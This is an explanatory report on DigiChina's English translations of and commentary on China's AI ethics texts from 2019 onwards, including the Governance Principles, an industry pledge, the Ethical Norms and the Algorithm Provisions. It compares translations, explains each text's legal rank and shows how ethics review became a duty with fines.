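# DigiChina's translations and commentary on China's AI ethics principles and ethics review rules, 2019 to 2026

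## What DigiChina is and how Chinese rules differ in legal force

DigiChina is a project at Stanford University that translates Chinese technology policy into English and publishes commentary on it. Its contributors have covered China's rules for data, cybersecurity and artificial intelligence (AI) since 2017.

Those rules include three national texts on ethics. The first, the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI (the Governance Principles), sets out eight principles for "responsible AI". An expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) released it on 17 June 2019. The same committee issued the Ethical Norms for New Generation AI (the Ethical Norms) on 25 September 2021. MOST and nine other bodies later issued the trial Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews (the 2023 Review Measures). These have been in force since 1 December 2023 and require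 certain research projects to go before an ethics committee. DigiChina translated the Governance Principles, but English-language readers rely mainly on translations by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for the two later texts. The three texts differ widely in legal force, which is hard to tell from their English titles.

### The project, its people and its formats

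DigiChina began by translating the New Generation AI Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017 and which set goals up to 2030. Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) had translated all of it into English by 1 August, in *Full Translation*, and DigiChina later counted this among its first major translations. The contributors then published through New America, a think tank in Washington. In 2018 the project received a grant of $250,000. The funders explained in The Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative's *AI Initiative Supporting Project to Translate and Contextualize Chinese AI Policy* that a useful debate about Chinese AI policy needed access to primary sources, which it often lacked.

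DigiChina became a joint project of New America's Cybersecurity Initiative and Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance in June 2019, the same month the Governance Principles were released. It has published new work on its Stanford site since March 2021. According to New America's *Visit digichina.stanford.edu for new and updated DigiChina publications* (2021), the older pieces moved there in October 2021, and the editors revise only the Stanford copies. DigiChina is now solely a Stanford project and names the Ford Foundation as its main funder. In June 2026, the newest item on its home page was a December 2025 report on Chinese open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run.

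Graham Webster, who was at Yale Law School in 2017, leads DigiChina and edits its work. DigiChina's contributors had published more than 80 translations and analyses by the time of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*. When the 2017 plan came out, Rogier Creemers was at the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands and Paul Triolo was an analyst at Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy. Creemers both translates and explains how Chinese policymaking works. Triolo and Kania, in *Translation*, translated the 2018 to 2020 plan from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and Webster edited their text. Helen Toner was director of strategy at CSET in August 2021, when Toner, Creemers and Webster (2021), in *Translation*, translated the draft of China's rules on recommendation algorithms. DigiChina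 and CSET therefore share some people, though each publishes under its own name.

DigiChina publishes in several formats, and the format determines whose opinion a reader is getting. A translation presents the Chinese text, sometimes with bracketed notes, without evaluating it. An editor's introduction, usually a paragraph or two, gives the editor's own view. In a forum, several specialists each write a short signed comment that represents only their own view. In the 2021 forum *Experts Examine China's Pioneering Draft Algorithm Regulations*, the editor introduces the draft, calling it "pioneering", and three specialists respond. A forum in May 2025 had eight specialists. DigiChina also publishes longer signed essays.

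Even a plain translation involves some judgement. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of the Governance Principles renders it as "safe/secure". Not every translation on the site is DigiChina's own work. The consultancy Concordia AI led the translation for DigiChina's August 2023 *Forum* on a draft AI law by Chinese scholars.

### What the 2017 plan promised on ethics

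The 2017 plan set the timetable for the later ethics texts. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, China was to begin establishing ethical norms, policies and regulations for AI "in some areas" by 2020. By 2025 it was to have an initial set of AI laws and regulations, a system of ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI security. The goal for 2030 is a more comprehensive body of law, along with ethical norms.

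A later chapter lists the work this would take. Officials were to study civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and to set up a system for tracing responsibility. They were also to write a code of conduct for people who research and design AI products. Self-driving vehicles and service robots would get safety rules early, because their use was already fairly advanced. The State Council placed the office for carrying out the plan inside MOST. In their part of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Triolo and Webster called MOST a "waning" ministry that had driven the plan to keep itself relevant. MOST's role in the plan may help explain why the first national ethics texts came from a committee under MOST rather than from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

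The joint introduction to the same analysis called the plan "packed with vagaries" but said it contained "real signals". Creemers compared the plan to a list for Santa and thought some phrases were included only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose consent the drafters needed. He also warned against dismissing it, since officials had spent political capital drafting it and considerable resources would follow. Triolo and Webster thought its attention to law and ethics showed unusual foresight.

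Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, also describe the plan as mostly a wish list. Some of the plan's target dates were met more closely than others. The Governance Principles appeared well before the end of 2020. By April 2025, however, Qiao-Franco and van Beek found only a patchwork of regulations for particular uses of AI. The State Council had put a general AI law on its legislative programmes for 2023 and 2024, but more pressing economic problems had since delayed it.

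### The ranks of Chinese rules

An official text's rank largely determines whether a company risks anything by ignoring it. The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lists the upper ranks. The Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) determines which of them may create fines.

Laws rank just below the Constitution. Only the National People's Congress (the national legislature) and its Standing Committee can pass them. A law can create any administrative penalty, including detention.

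State Council regulations rank next and are issued by an order that the premier signs. They may establish fines, confiscations and closures as penalties, but not detention. If a law already punishes an act, a regulation must stay within the types and amounts of penalty set by that law.

Ministry rules rank below laws and State Council regulations. Ministries, commissions and certain other central agencies issue them, jointly where a subject falls under more than one agency, and the head of the department signs the order. The rules must carry out a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order, and may not add to anyone's obligations without a basis in one of these. A ministry rule can spell out a fine that a law or regulation already provides or, where neither yet covers the matter, set a limited fine of its own.

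The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying the penalty law, sets the limit at 100,000 yuan, about $15,000 at the time, or 200,000 yuan for breaches that have harmful consequences and concern life and health or financial security. A ministry that wants a higher limit needs the State Council's approval. NPC Observer's *State Council Modernizes Mechanism for Overseeing Local Lawmaking and Administrative Rulemaking* explains that the State Council also reviews ministry rules and may annul them. The regulation on recommendation algorithms in force since 1 March 2022 (the Algorithm Provisions) is a ministry rule, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek list it among the texts that give a basis for fines.

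Ministries also publish many lower-ranking documents, which Chinese officials call normative documents. The General Office of the State Council's *国务院办公厅关于加强行政规范性文件制定和监督管理工作的通知* (2018), a notice to all ministries and provinces, defines them as documents that affect the rights and duties of citizens or organisations and have general binding force. Administrative bodies can issue them within their powers, as can organisations that a law or regulation has authorised to manage public affairs. Normative documents may not create penalties or licences, or unlawfully add to anyone's duties. In 2021 the State Council declared any penalty written into one void. A normative document can therefore oblige a company to do something, but any fine has to come from a higher-ranking text.

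The 2023 Review Measures rank as a normative document. The link to the Chinese original in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) leads to the normative documents section of MOST's website. The title alone does not show the rank, because ministries use "Measures" for both rules and normative documents. CSET's introduction calls the text a "regulation", a word that English writers apply to at least three of these ranks.

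Principles from an expert committee rank lower still. The Legislation Law gives such a committee no power to make rules, and it cannot issue a normative document unless a law or regulation gives it authority over public affairs. The Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms both came out in the committee's name. MOST posted the Ethical Norms on its website, which makes them look official but doesn't change who issued them. Industry pledges rank lowest. Companies or trade associations write them, and no authority can fine a signatory merely for breaking one.

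The general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council also issue joint opinions, as they did on science and technology ethics on 21 March 2022. The Legislation Law gives these opinions no rank, and the penalty law does not allow them to create fines. Their weight is political because they show every ministry what the leadership wants done, and ministries base their own rules on them. MOST and its partners cited the 2022 Opinions, alongside a law, as a basis for the 2023 Review Measures.

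Small differences in title can show how authoritative a document is. MOST titled its July 2021 draft "Guiding Opinions". The two offices downgraded it to "Opinions", a less authoritative kind of document, according to the translators' notes to CSET's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* and to CSET's translation of the final version.

### Binding, vague and signalling

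Rank shows what a text can legally do, but readers still have to check what its articles require. Three tests help with this.

A provision is binding if it places a duty on named parties, an authority can enforce that duty, and breach has a stated consequence. Checking this for a normative document usually means tracing its references to higher-ranking rules to see whether a law sets the consequence.

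A provision is vague if its wording is too general for a developer to tell what would count as a breach. The 2017 plan's call for an "ethical and moral multi-level judgment structure" is an example.

Signalling means showing officials, firms or foreign governments what the state intends or values, without creating a duty. The plan as a whole does this, since it assigns tasks to government departments and sets no penalty for a company that disregards its passages on ethics.

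A single text can meet more than one of these tests. A duty that is both binding and vague is awkward for a developer, because the enforcing authority then decides, perhaps after the fact, what the words required.

DigiChina's contributors seldom used these labels, though the 2017 analysis, which refers to "vagaries" and "real signals", comes closer than most to doing so. Unless Webster, Creemers, Toner or Triolo stated a view of a text's force, a verdict of "binding" or "vague" is an inference from the text's wording and rank, and it would be wrong to attribute it to them.

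### Who translated which text

| Text | Date | Issuer | Rank | English translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles | 17 June 2019 | Expert committee under MOST | Expert committee principles | DigiChina |
| Ethical Norms | 25 September 2021 | The same committee | Expert committee principles | CSET |
| 2023 Review Measures | Published 8 October 2023, in force 1 December 2023 | MOST and nine other bodies | Ministry normative document | CSET |

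DigiChina's list of work has a category for translations, but searches found no DigiChina translation of the Ethical Norms or the 2023 Review Measures. The headlines of DigiChina's newsletter between January 2023 and May 2025 don't mention the Measures either. CSET's translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), refers readers to DigiChina for the 2017 plan and the Governance Principles, so the two collections partly complement each other.

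CSET's English translation of the final 2023 Review Measures is dated 3 April 2025, about a year and a half after MOST published the original, although CSET had also translated the April 2023 draft. The Ethical Norms exist in at least one other English version, from a third party's website. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces that version in its entry *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence*. DigiChina translates the name of the issuing committee as "Expert Committee", while CSET uses "Specialist Committee".

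## 2019: the Governance Principles and the industry pledge

Seven people wrote China's first national text on AI ethics. According to the Chinese release notice, the office that carries out the 2017 plan set up the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee to study legal, ethical and social questions and to promote global governance of AI. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* explains that this MOST office brings together representatives of 15 ministries and commissions. DigiChina dates the committee to March 2019, while Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February.

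Xue Lan chaired the committee. He was dean of Schwarzman College at Tsinghua University in Beijing and had sat on an earlier AI advisory committee under MOST. Three members came from other universities, and Zeng Yi came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two members were Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of Megvii, which makes facial recognition software.

The release notice calls the Governance Principles the committee's main task for the year. Committee members collected suggestions online, held repeated expert discussions and consulted outside parties. The notice describes the result as a framework and a guide to action, but does not say it is binding.

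### What the eight principles require

Under the preamble, all "parties related to AI development" should follow the principles. None of the eight carries a sanction. They differ slightly in whether they identify who has to act and whether anyone could measure compliance. DigiChina's translation supports the following reading, but DigiChina did not grade the principles.

| Principle | Main demands | Who has to act | Measurable requirement |
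|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Harmony and friendliness | Serve human well-being, avoid misuse, prohibit abuse | No one in particular | None, and no definition of abuse |
| 2. Fairness and justice | Eliminate bias and discrimination, from data collection to final use | No one in particular | None, and no test for bias |
| 3. Inclusivity and sharing | Save resources, narrow regional gaps, avoid data and platform monopolies | No one in particular | None |
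| 4. Respect for privacy | Protect the right to know and to choose, set limits on the use of personal data | No one in particular | Only through other laws, which determine what counts as illegal collection |
| 5. Secure/safe and controllable | Improve transparency and reliability, gradually achieve auditability | "AI systems" | None, and no date or standard |
| 6. Shared responsibility | Obey laws and ethics, establish accountability, give notice of risks | Developers, users and other interested parties | Partly: an inspector could check whether a notice exists |
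| 7. Open collaboration | Cooperate across disciplines and borders, work towards international standards | No one in particular, though much of it is work for governments | None |
| 8. Agile governance | Find and resolve risks early, study the risks of more advanced AI | No one in particular, though much of it is work for governments | None |

Principle six comes closest to a legal duty because it requires developers and users to obey laws and regulations strictly. They already had to do that, and the principle adds no penalty beyond those in the laws themselves.

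Under principle five, AI systems should "gradually achieve auditability". The text doesn't specify who the auditor is, what the auditor checks or which records to keep, so a developer who wanted to comply would have nothing definite to do. "Gradually" also sets no deadline, so a company whose system can't yet be audited can reply that it is making progress. By the three tests set out earlier, the phrase is vague and not binding. It still had some value as a signal to companies in 2019 that officials might one day want to inspect their systems.

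In principle six, the Chinese sentence translated as "establish an AI accountability mechanism" has no subject, so it is unclear who should establish the mechanism. It could be an internal complaints procedure if the task falls to each company, or probably a law on liability if it falls to the state. The second reading is more likely, because the 2017 plan had already given officials the job of studying liability and tracing responsibility. Zhang (2019), in *New principles in place for future AI growth*, also presented the principles as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. On either reading, the mechanism is supposed to clarify the responsibilities of developers, users and beneficiaries, which remain unclear until somebody establishes it.

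### Two English versions

English readers can choose between DigiChina's translation and an official one, the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The state-owned newspaper China Daily published the official translation on the day of release, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) posted the same text. Comparing the two translations with the Chinese original shows differences that affect how strict the principles look.

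Principle five is titled *anquan kekong*, which DigiChina translates as "secure/safe and controllable" and China Daily as "Safety and Controllability". The China Daily version reads like ordinary engineering language and hides the link to state security policy, where the Chinese phrase is common. DigiChina's slash is clumsy but preserves both senses of *anquan*. Later in the same principle, however, DigiChina has "AI security assessment" where China Daily has "AI safety assessment", so a reader of either version would miss the ambiguity.

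DigiChina's translation follows the Chinese closely on auditing. Its phrase "gradually achieve auditability" sets a definite goal, though without a deadline. In China Daily's version, the goal is only to make systems "easier to audit", which any small improvement would satisfy.

The China Daily text also changes the strength of several principles, adding two prohibitions that are not in the Chinese and weakening the only one that is. In Chinese, principle two calls for eliminating bias and discrimination, and China Daily adds "as much as possible". Principle four "opposes" (*fandui*) the theft and leaking of personal data, and principle six calls for guarding against (*fangfan*) the illegal use of AI. China Daily has "strictly prohibited" for both, while DigiChina's "combat" and "prevent" are closer to the Chinese. The Chinese verb for "prohibit" (*jinzhi*) appears only in principle one,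 which covers abuse and malicious use, and China Daily translates it as "prevent".

Other changes seem aimed at foreign readers. The Chinese preamble refers to sustainable development, which China Daily turns into the UN's sustainable development goals. "Orderly" competition becomes "fair" competition. Both English versions refer to "human rights", but the Chinese term is *renlei quanyi*, roughly the rights and interests of humankind, rather than *renquan*, the usual term for human rights.

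### DigiChina's introduction

DigiChina published its translation with an introduction and no other commentary. The introduction is still on the New America page, but the copy on DigiChina's current site, at Stanford, contains only the translation.

The introduction covers the committee's origin and membership. It says the science minister, Wang Zhigang, announced in May that the committee was drafting principles, and that the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to its first meeting. It also describes the principles as part of a "flurry" of similar efforts. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that MOST and the city government support, had released its Beijing AI Principles on 28 May, and an industry alliance followed with a draft pledge on 31 May.

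The introduction gives no opinion on whether the principles bind anyone or are too vague to apply. The headline comes closest, with an "expert group offers" principles, and the subheading describes the committee as linked to MOST. This wording is more careful than much of what others wrote. Liu attributed the text to "the AI branch of the Chinese government". AGORA's archive entry, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the eight principles "aspirational" but also records that the central government "enacted" them, which suggests a higher status than they have.

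### The industry pledge

DigiChina said more about the draft Joint Pledge on Artificial Intelligence Industry Self-Discipline (the Joint Pledge), which it translated on the same day. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had opened the draft for comment until 30 June. DigiChina's introduction called the contents "relatively general". It still thought the draft could become an important common starting point for Chinese AI developers, because phrases such as "secure/safe and controllable" and "self-discipline" matched the wording of China's wider digital policy and the alliance appeared to be "pseudo-official". The alliance's founders included a research academy under MIIT, which led the group, and its vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. DigiChina cautioned that it was unclear whether every member would sign.

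MOST and MIIT were each involved in an ethics text within three weeks, and an earlier DigiChina forum, *Online Symposium*, helps explain why. In it, Triolo and Stix observed that no Chinese regulator clearly "owns" oversight of AI and that government bodies were competing for the leading role.

Although the Joint Pledge ranks below the Governance Principles, parts of it are more concrete. The signatories make the commitments themselves, so it is clear who has to act. In DigiChina's translation, Article 5 requires that humans be able to take over a system promptly, and Article 9 lists the grounds on which algorithms may not discriminate, including race, gender, age and religious belief. An outsider could test a product against either article. Article 8 calls for responsibilities clear enough to identify the responsible party promptly when harm occurs, and it suggests insurance to spread the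 cost. The draft has no penalties, but signatories accept "society's supervision", and the alliance interprets the text.

Danit Gal, a researcher on AI ethics in East Asia, rated Article 10 more highly than DigiChina had rated the pledge as a whole. In an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, Gal called the article unique, both in China and globally, because it commits companies to carry out ethical reviews and build industry supervision. Gal thought this would bring much stronger enforcement and oversight if the pledge ever took effect. That assessment seems generous, because Article 10 contains no procedure for a review and calls for supervision to be built "progressively", which postpones the difficult work much as "gradually achieve auditability" does.

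Later research supports the label "pseudo-official". Luong and Arnold (2021) examined the alliance's 567 members in the CSET study *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*. Of these, 511 were companies, but state-owned enterprises and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair seats. The alliance also channels public money. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million yuan in research subsidies and 20 million yuan from a state-backed fund. A start-up hoping for similar support would have a reason to sign the alliance's pledge.

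IT Home (2025), a Chinese technology news site, reported that the alliance issued a set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 and that an expanded version followed in July 2025. The MIIT academy planned to work with signatories on disclosure and testing. The 2019 draft did not include either as a way of checking on signatories.

### The special report of October 2019

DigiChina published its first long treatment of Chinese AI policy, a special report, four months after the Governance Principles. The report gathered contributions from 14 specialists, and its editors put the articles online over the following months. Three contributors discussed matters relevant to the principles, but none assessed the text itself.

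Karman Lucero argued in DigiChina's *In China, Planning Towards AI Policy Paralysis* (2020) that China's approach to planning for AI was making the technology harder to govern. AI is new and hard to define, so officials need room to experiment and make mistakes, but the Communist Party was tightening its control over ministries, courts and companies. Officials who can't tell what the leadership wants may find it safest to do nothing, and a plan that makes AI a political priority makes mistakes riskier. At least 15 agencies had helped to draft the 2017 plan, and Chinese agencies have a history of infighting. Civil society organisations could not compensate because the government had cracked down on them.

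Lucero thought the 2017 plan was no vaguer than other countries' AI documents, but that it signalled political control as well as intent. Existing law also gave little guidance. The Cybersecurity Law, for example, requires network operators to "respect social morality", and Lucero cited the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, on how little such language changed behaviour. The example shows that a text of the highest rank can be as vague as one from an expert committee, such as the Governance Principles.

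Lucero admitted that nobody knew for certain why China had so few AI laws, and the forecast of paralysis has been only partly right. The Algorithm Provisions were in force by March 2022. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) found that the CAC had taken the strongest action on AI governance and relied most on rules, while MOST was working on ethics principles and review boards. The CAC reports directly to the party's Central Committee, so political centralisation may have helped the regulator closest to the leadership to act.

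Benjamin Larsen's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (DigiChina, 2019) reports that by August 2019 MOST had chosen 15 companies to run open platforms for particular fields, such as Baidu for self-driving cars and Tencent for medical imaging. Other companies build on these platforms, so the chosen ones largely set the technical standards. Larsen calls them "regulatory stakeholders". Alibaba, for instance, was responsible for keeping its partners in smart-city projects within the law. The article does not discuss ethics, but it makes it less surprising that JD.com and Megvii were on the expert committee, since MOST was already relying on large companies to help govern the industry.

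Gal also appears in the special report, interviewed by Costigan (2020) in *Four Specialists Describe Their Diverse Approaches to China's AI Development*. Speaking of international bodies, Gal said that putting a "wish-list of principles" into practice locally is much harder than getting 40 people to agree on one.

DigiChina planned a second special report on ethics, governance and strategy, which might have assessed the Governance Principles directly. Its series page lists only two articles from that report, one on the workforce for automation and one on technological self-reliance.

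### Principles and practice

The fullest check on these readings came from outside DigiChina, in *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati 2021), a report for the Berlin research institute MERICS. Arcesati called the Governance Principles the most official statement so far of China's approach to AI ethics, but found a large gap between broad principles and the standards, laws and company rules needed to apply them. Other countries had this gap too, but it was wider in China because the party relies on AI for political control.

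Some of the most telling evidence comes from Megvii, because one of its executives helped to write the principles. Megvii was one of the few Chinese companies with an internal AI ethics committee, which was supposed to investigate problems and advise the board. One of the listed members said he had never joined, and Arcesati could not establish that the committee had changed anything. The MERICS report also lists Megvii among several companies associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities, and notes that a number of Chinese video-surveillance projects required the ability to detect Uighurs. Such tracking is hard to reconcile with the principle that calls for eliminating discrimination at every stage from data collection to use.

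Arcesati explained the apparent contradiction by how the party uses its terms. "Societal security" in principle one means stability as the party defines it, and takes priority over individual freedoms. Elsa Kania, a specialist on Chinese military technology, had made a similar point about the phrase in DigiChina's earlier forum. China Daily's translation, "social security", obscures this meaning because most English readers will think of pensions.

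The evidence on regulation is more mixed, and some of it counts against Lucero, who had described smart medical products as largely unregulated. By mid-2021, Arcesati counted about a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria for AI in health care, more than in other sectors. Consumer pressure had also moved officials to act. After users objected to the face-swapping app ZAO in 2019, regulators ordered its owner to make changes, and rules on labelling deepfakes soon followed. Arcesati does not credit the Governance Principles with either result.

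Even in health care, regulators concentrated on data security and treated medical AI as a kind of equipment, which left bias in the systems largely unaddressed. Hospitals already had ethics review committees, but these had no authority over the technology companies that developed most of the AI. In several provinces and cities, the committees also had no one with technical knowledge of AI.

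## 2021 and 2022: the Ethical Norms and the first legal duty of ethics review

Three official Chinese texts called for ethics review of AI or algorithms in the autumn of 2021. Nine agencies included it in a policy document on 17 September, and the expert committee behind the Governance Principles included it in the Ethical Norms on 25 September. On 16 November the CAC approved the Algorithm Provisions, which require companies to have a system for these reviews. Of the three, only the Algorithm Provisions set a penalty.

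### The Ethical Norms

The Ethical Norms apply to individuals, companies and other institutions, and open with six basic norms for all AI activities. In CSET's translation, these cover human welfare, fairness and justice, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and the "cultivation of ethics", which means learning about AI ethics without underestimating or exaggerating the risks. The committee grouped the other 18 norms, which are more specific, by activity. The examples below follow the third-party translation in AGORA.

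| Group | Activities covered | Norms | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Planning, policy, regulation, standards, supervision | 5 | Monitor risks and set up early warnings; do not misuse power to infringe legal rights |
| Research and development | Scientific research, technology and product development | 4 | Improve data quality; strengthen ethics review to avoid bias |
| Supply | Production, operation and sale | 4 | Tell users that a product contains AI; prepare emergency and compensation plans |
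| Use | Purchase, consumption and operation | 5 | Evaluate products before use; do not use AI for illegal activities |

The 2019 text mostly left open who had to act, and the Ethical Norms partly solve this by grouping their provisions by activity. A company selling an AI product can see that the supply norms are meant for it, and an inspector could easily check whether the company tells users that the product contains AI. Officials have their own norms, which include the 2019 principles on agile governance and open collaboration. AGORA nevertheless describes the Ethical Norms as applying mainly to the private sector.

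The Norms also go further on human control than the 2019 Governance Principles, which mentioned only a right to know and to choose. In CSET's translation of the Norms, humans have the right to accept or reject AI services, to withdraw from an interaction with AI at any time and to terminate a system's operations at any time. It is unclear who holds the right to terminate a system, since it can hardly belong to every user of a shared service.

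Other passages are as vague as before. Article 12 repeats the 2019 goal of gradually making AI auditable, supervisable, traceable and trustworthy. It adds "verifiable" and "predictable" but still sets no deadline. Under Article 13, developers should "strengthen ethics review" when they collect data and develop algorithms, but the article doesn't specify who should carry out the review or how. "Strengthen" implies that companies already had some form of ethics review, whereas Arcesati's MERICS report from the same year had found that few Chinese companies had an internal AI ethics committee.

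CSET's introduction points out that the Norms do not specify how they are to be enforced and mention no punishments. The closing articles make the committee responsible for explaining the Norms and guiding their implementation. Government departments, companies, universities and associations may, but need not, write more detailed norms of their own.

In an interview on Tsinghua University's website, Xue Lan, the committee's chair, explained the Norms' purpose by saying that small problems with a new technology can build up until the whole of society opposes it. Xue said the Norms gave companies a fairly clear standard and government departments a useful guide. The committee released them at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing, because Xue expected the news to spread best from there. The Norms count as signalling by the tests set out earlier, and Xue's account is consistent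 with that.

AGORA lists the Norms as proposed but not yet enacted, although Article 25 puts them into effect on publication. This label, like AGORA's "enacted" label for the Governance Principles, is a poor guide to legal force. DigiChina does not appear to have published any comment on the Ethical Norms.

### How ethics review entered Article 7

The Algorithm Provisions are narrower than the Norms. They cover companies that use algorithms to generate, recommend, rank, filter or dispatch when providing information online, including social media, online shopping and ride-hailing companies. The CAC published a draft on 27 August 2021 and accepted comments until 26 September.

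Article 7 lists the internal systems that a provider must have. In DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), the list covers user registration, content checks, checks on how the algorithms work, security assessment, incident response and data protection. It does not mention ethics. Creemers updated the draft translation for the final version, DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), in which "technology ethics review" is second in the list. The final article also adds systems against telecoms and online fraud and requires "technical measures" as well as management systems.

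Webster wrote a summary of changes for the final translation. It covers five points:

- three more agencies share responsibility with the CAC
- providers may not generate fake news
- a ban on discriminatory user tags has gone
- older users get specific protection
- providers may not use algorithms for monopolistic behaviour

Webster wrote that the new version "include[s]" these changes, and did not claim to list them all. The list omits a higher maximum fine and the ethics review, which is the change that matters most for the history of ethics review.

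Chinese officials did draw attention to it. In March 2022 the CAC published a commentary on the legal thinking behind the Provisions, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translated it. According to CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, the drafters added ethics review to Article 7 after the August draft, to guide companies to take the ethics of technology seriously. The commentary also cites the Governance Principles as an example of broad agreement on values, but it does not trace Article 7 to them.

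Article 8 changed in the same direction. The draft barred algorithmic models that go against "public order and good customs", for example by leading users to addiction. The final text bars models that violate laws and regulations or "ethics and morals". Even the CAC's commentary quotes the draft wording, so anyone citing the Provisions should check which version a source uses.

The ethics review in Article 7 probably came from a policy document that nine agencies, including the CAC and MOST, issued while the draft was open for comment. In it, the agencies told companies to set up a "technology ethics review system" (*keji lunli shencha zhidu*), using the same Chinese term for ethics review as the final Article 7. English readers could easily miss this because DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) leaves the phrase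 out of the sentence on companies' responsibilities and, in an earlier passage, translates ethics review as "investigation into science and technology ethics". The English report by the state news agency Xinhua, *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021), did mention "sci-tech ethical review systems". No source confirms that Article 7 drew on the policy document, and MOST did not sign the final Provisions.

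Article 7 seems to be the first ethics review duty written specifically for online algorithms, but it may not be the first in Chinese law to apply to technology companies. The national legislature also amended the Law on Progress of Science and Technology in 2021. A later draft on AI ethics, in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026), cites that law as a legal basis.

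### From a breach to a fine

Under Article 31, when a provider breaches Article 7, the authority must first check whether a law or State Council regulation already covers the breach. If one does, that higher-ranking text determines the penalty. The August draft had no such clause.

This priority can greatly affect the size of a fine. A DigiChina analysis of enforcement procedures that the CAC drafted in September 2022 mentions the CAC's $1.2 billion fine against the ride-hailing company Didi, imposed partly for breaching the Personal Information Protection Law. A provider without an adequate system for protecting personal data, which Article 7 also requires, could therefore face a much larger fine than the one in the Provisions. A provider without an ethics review could face a much larger fine only if a law or State Council regulation already punishes that failure.

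If no higher-ranking law or regulation applies, the CAC, MIIT, the police, the market regulator or their local offices can issue a warning or a public criticism and order the provider to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, the authority orders a temporary suspension of information updates and fines the provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Conduct that also breaks public order law or criminal law can lead to separate penalties.

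The suspension would probably hurt a large platform more than the fine, because a news or video app that can't add anything new soon loses its audience.

Article 7 is binding because it places a duty on named parties, several authorities can enforce it, and Article 31 states the consequence of a breach. But the Provisions don't specify who carries out the review, which algorithms they examine, what they look for or whether the company has to follow their conclusions. A company with a token review system therefore can't tell whether it has done enough, although one with no system is clearly in breach. There was no procedure until the 2023 Review Measures. This reading is based on the text alone, and no DigiChina contributor appears to have published an assessment of the ethics review requirement.

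Article 4 of the Provisions requires providers to observe social morality, professional ethics and fairness, but neither of the articles on breaches of specific duties mentions Article 4. Authorities handle breaches of duties towards children, older people, workers and consumers under other laws and rules, and the Provisions set no fine of their own for these breaches.

### Three specialists on the draft

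DigiChina published comments by Toner, Creemers and Triolo on 27 August 2021, the day the draft came out. They could not have been discussing ethics review, because it was not yet in the text.

Creemers focused mainly on who gained rights against whom. The draft applied to internet companies and was not intended to cover government bodies' use of algorithms. He saw the same pattern in the Personal Information Protection Law. Both texts gave consumers and employees more protection from companies, but the drafters avoided creating strong, enforceable rights for citizens against the state. He also thought the rules reflected the party's paternalism about the morality of online services, an attitude he found largely absent in Europe and the United States.

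The final text did not extend to government bodies, and it weakened some of users' rights against companies while strengthening others. The draft let users demand an explanation and a remedy if they believed an algorithm had seriously affected their interests. The final text dropped this right and instead required the provider to explain and to bear liability according to law. However, a provider that fails to explain can now be fined under Article 31, whereas the draft left such cases to other laws. The final text also added an explicit reference to pay, rest and holidays for workers who take jobs through an app.

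Creemers also criticised the draft's maximum fine of 30,000 yuan, about $4,600, as minimal for online giants with billions in turnover. He traced the figure to a limit set on ministry rules in 1996, when the sum was worth far more. Since the legislature had recently revised the penalty law, he expected the amounts to rise before long.

The fines rose within three months. The State Council's notice of 15 November 2021 set the general limit at 100,000 yuan, and the CAC approved the final Provisions the next day with the same maximum. The timing suggests that the drafters chose the highest fine they could then set without special approval. Under the notice, such fines are a stopgap for urgent needs. If a ministry wants to keep one long term and it needs a firmer legal basis, the ministry should ask the State Council to have it written into a law or regulation. Creemers was right about the direction,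 but his objection still holds, because 100,000 yuan is also trivial for a company of that size.

Toner considered much of the draft common sense, such as the duties to obey the law and keep data secure, but had more doubts about the new duties for recommendation algorithms. For example, Toner asked how an app like Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, could comply with a ban on addicting its users when its algorithm serves one video after another to keep them watching. The final text keeps the ban but does not define addiction.

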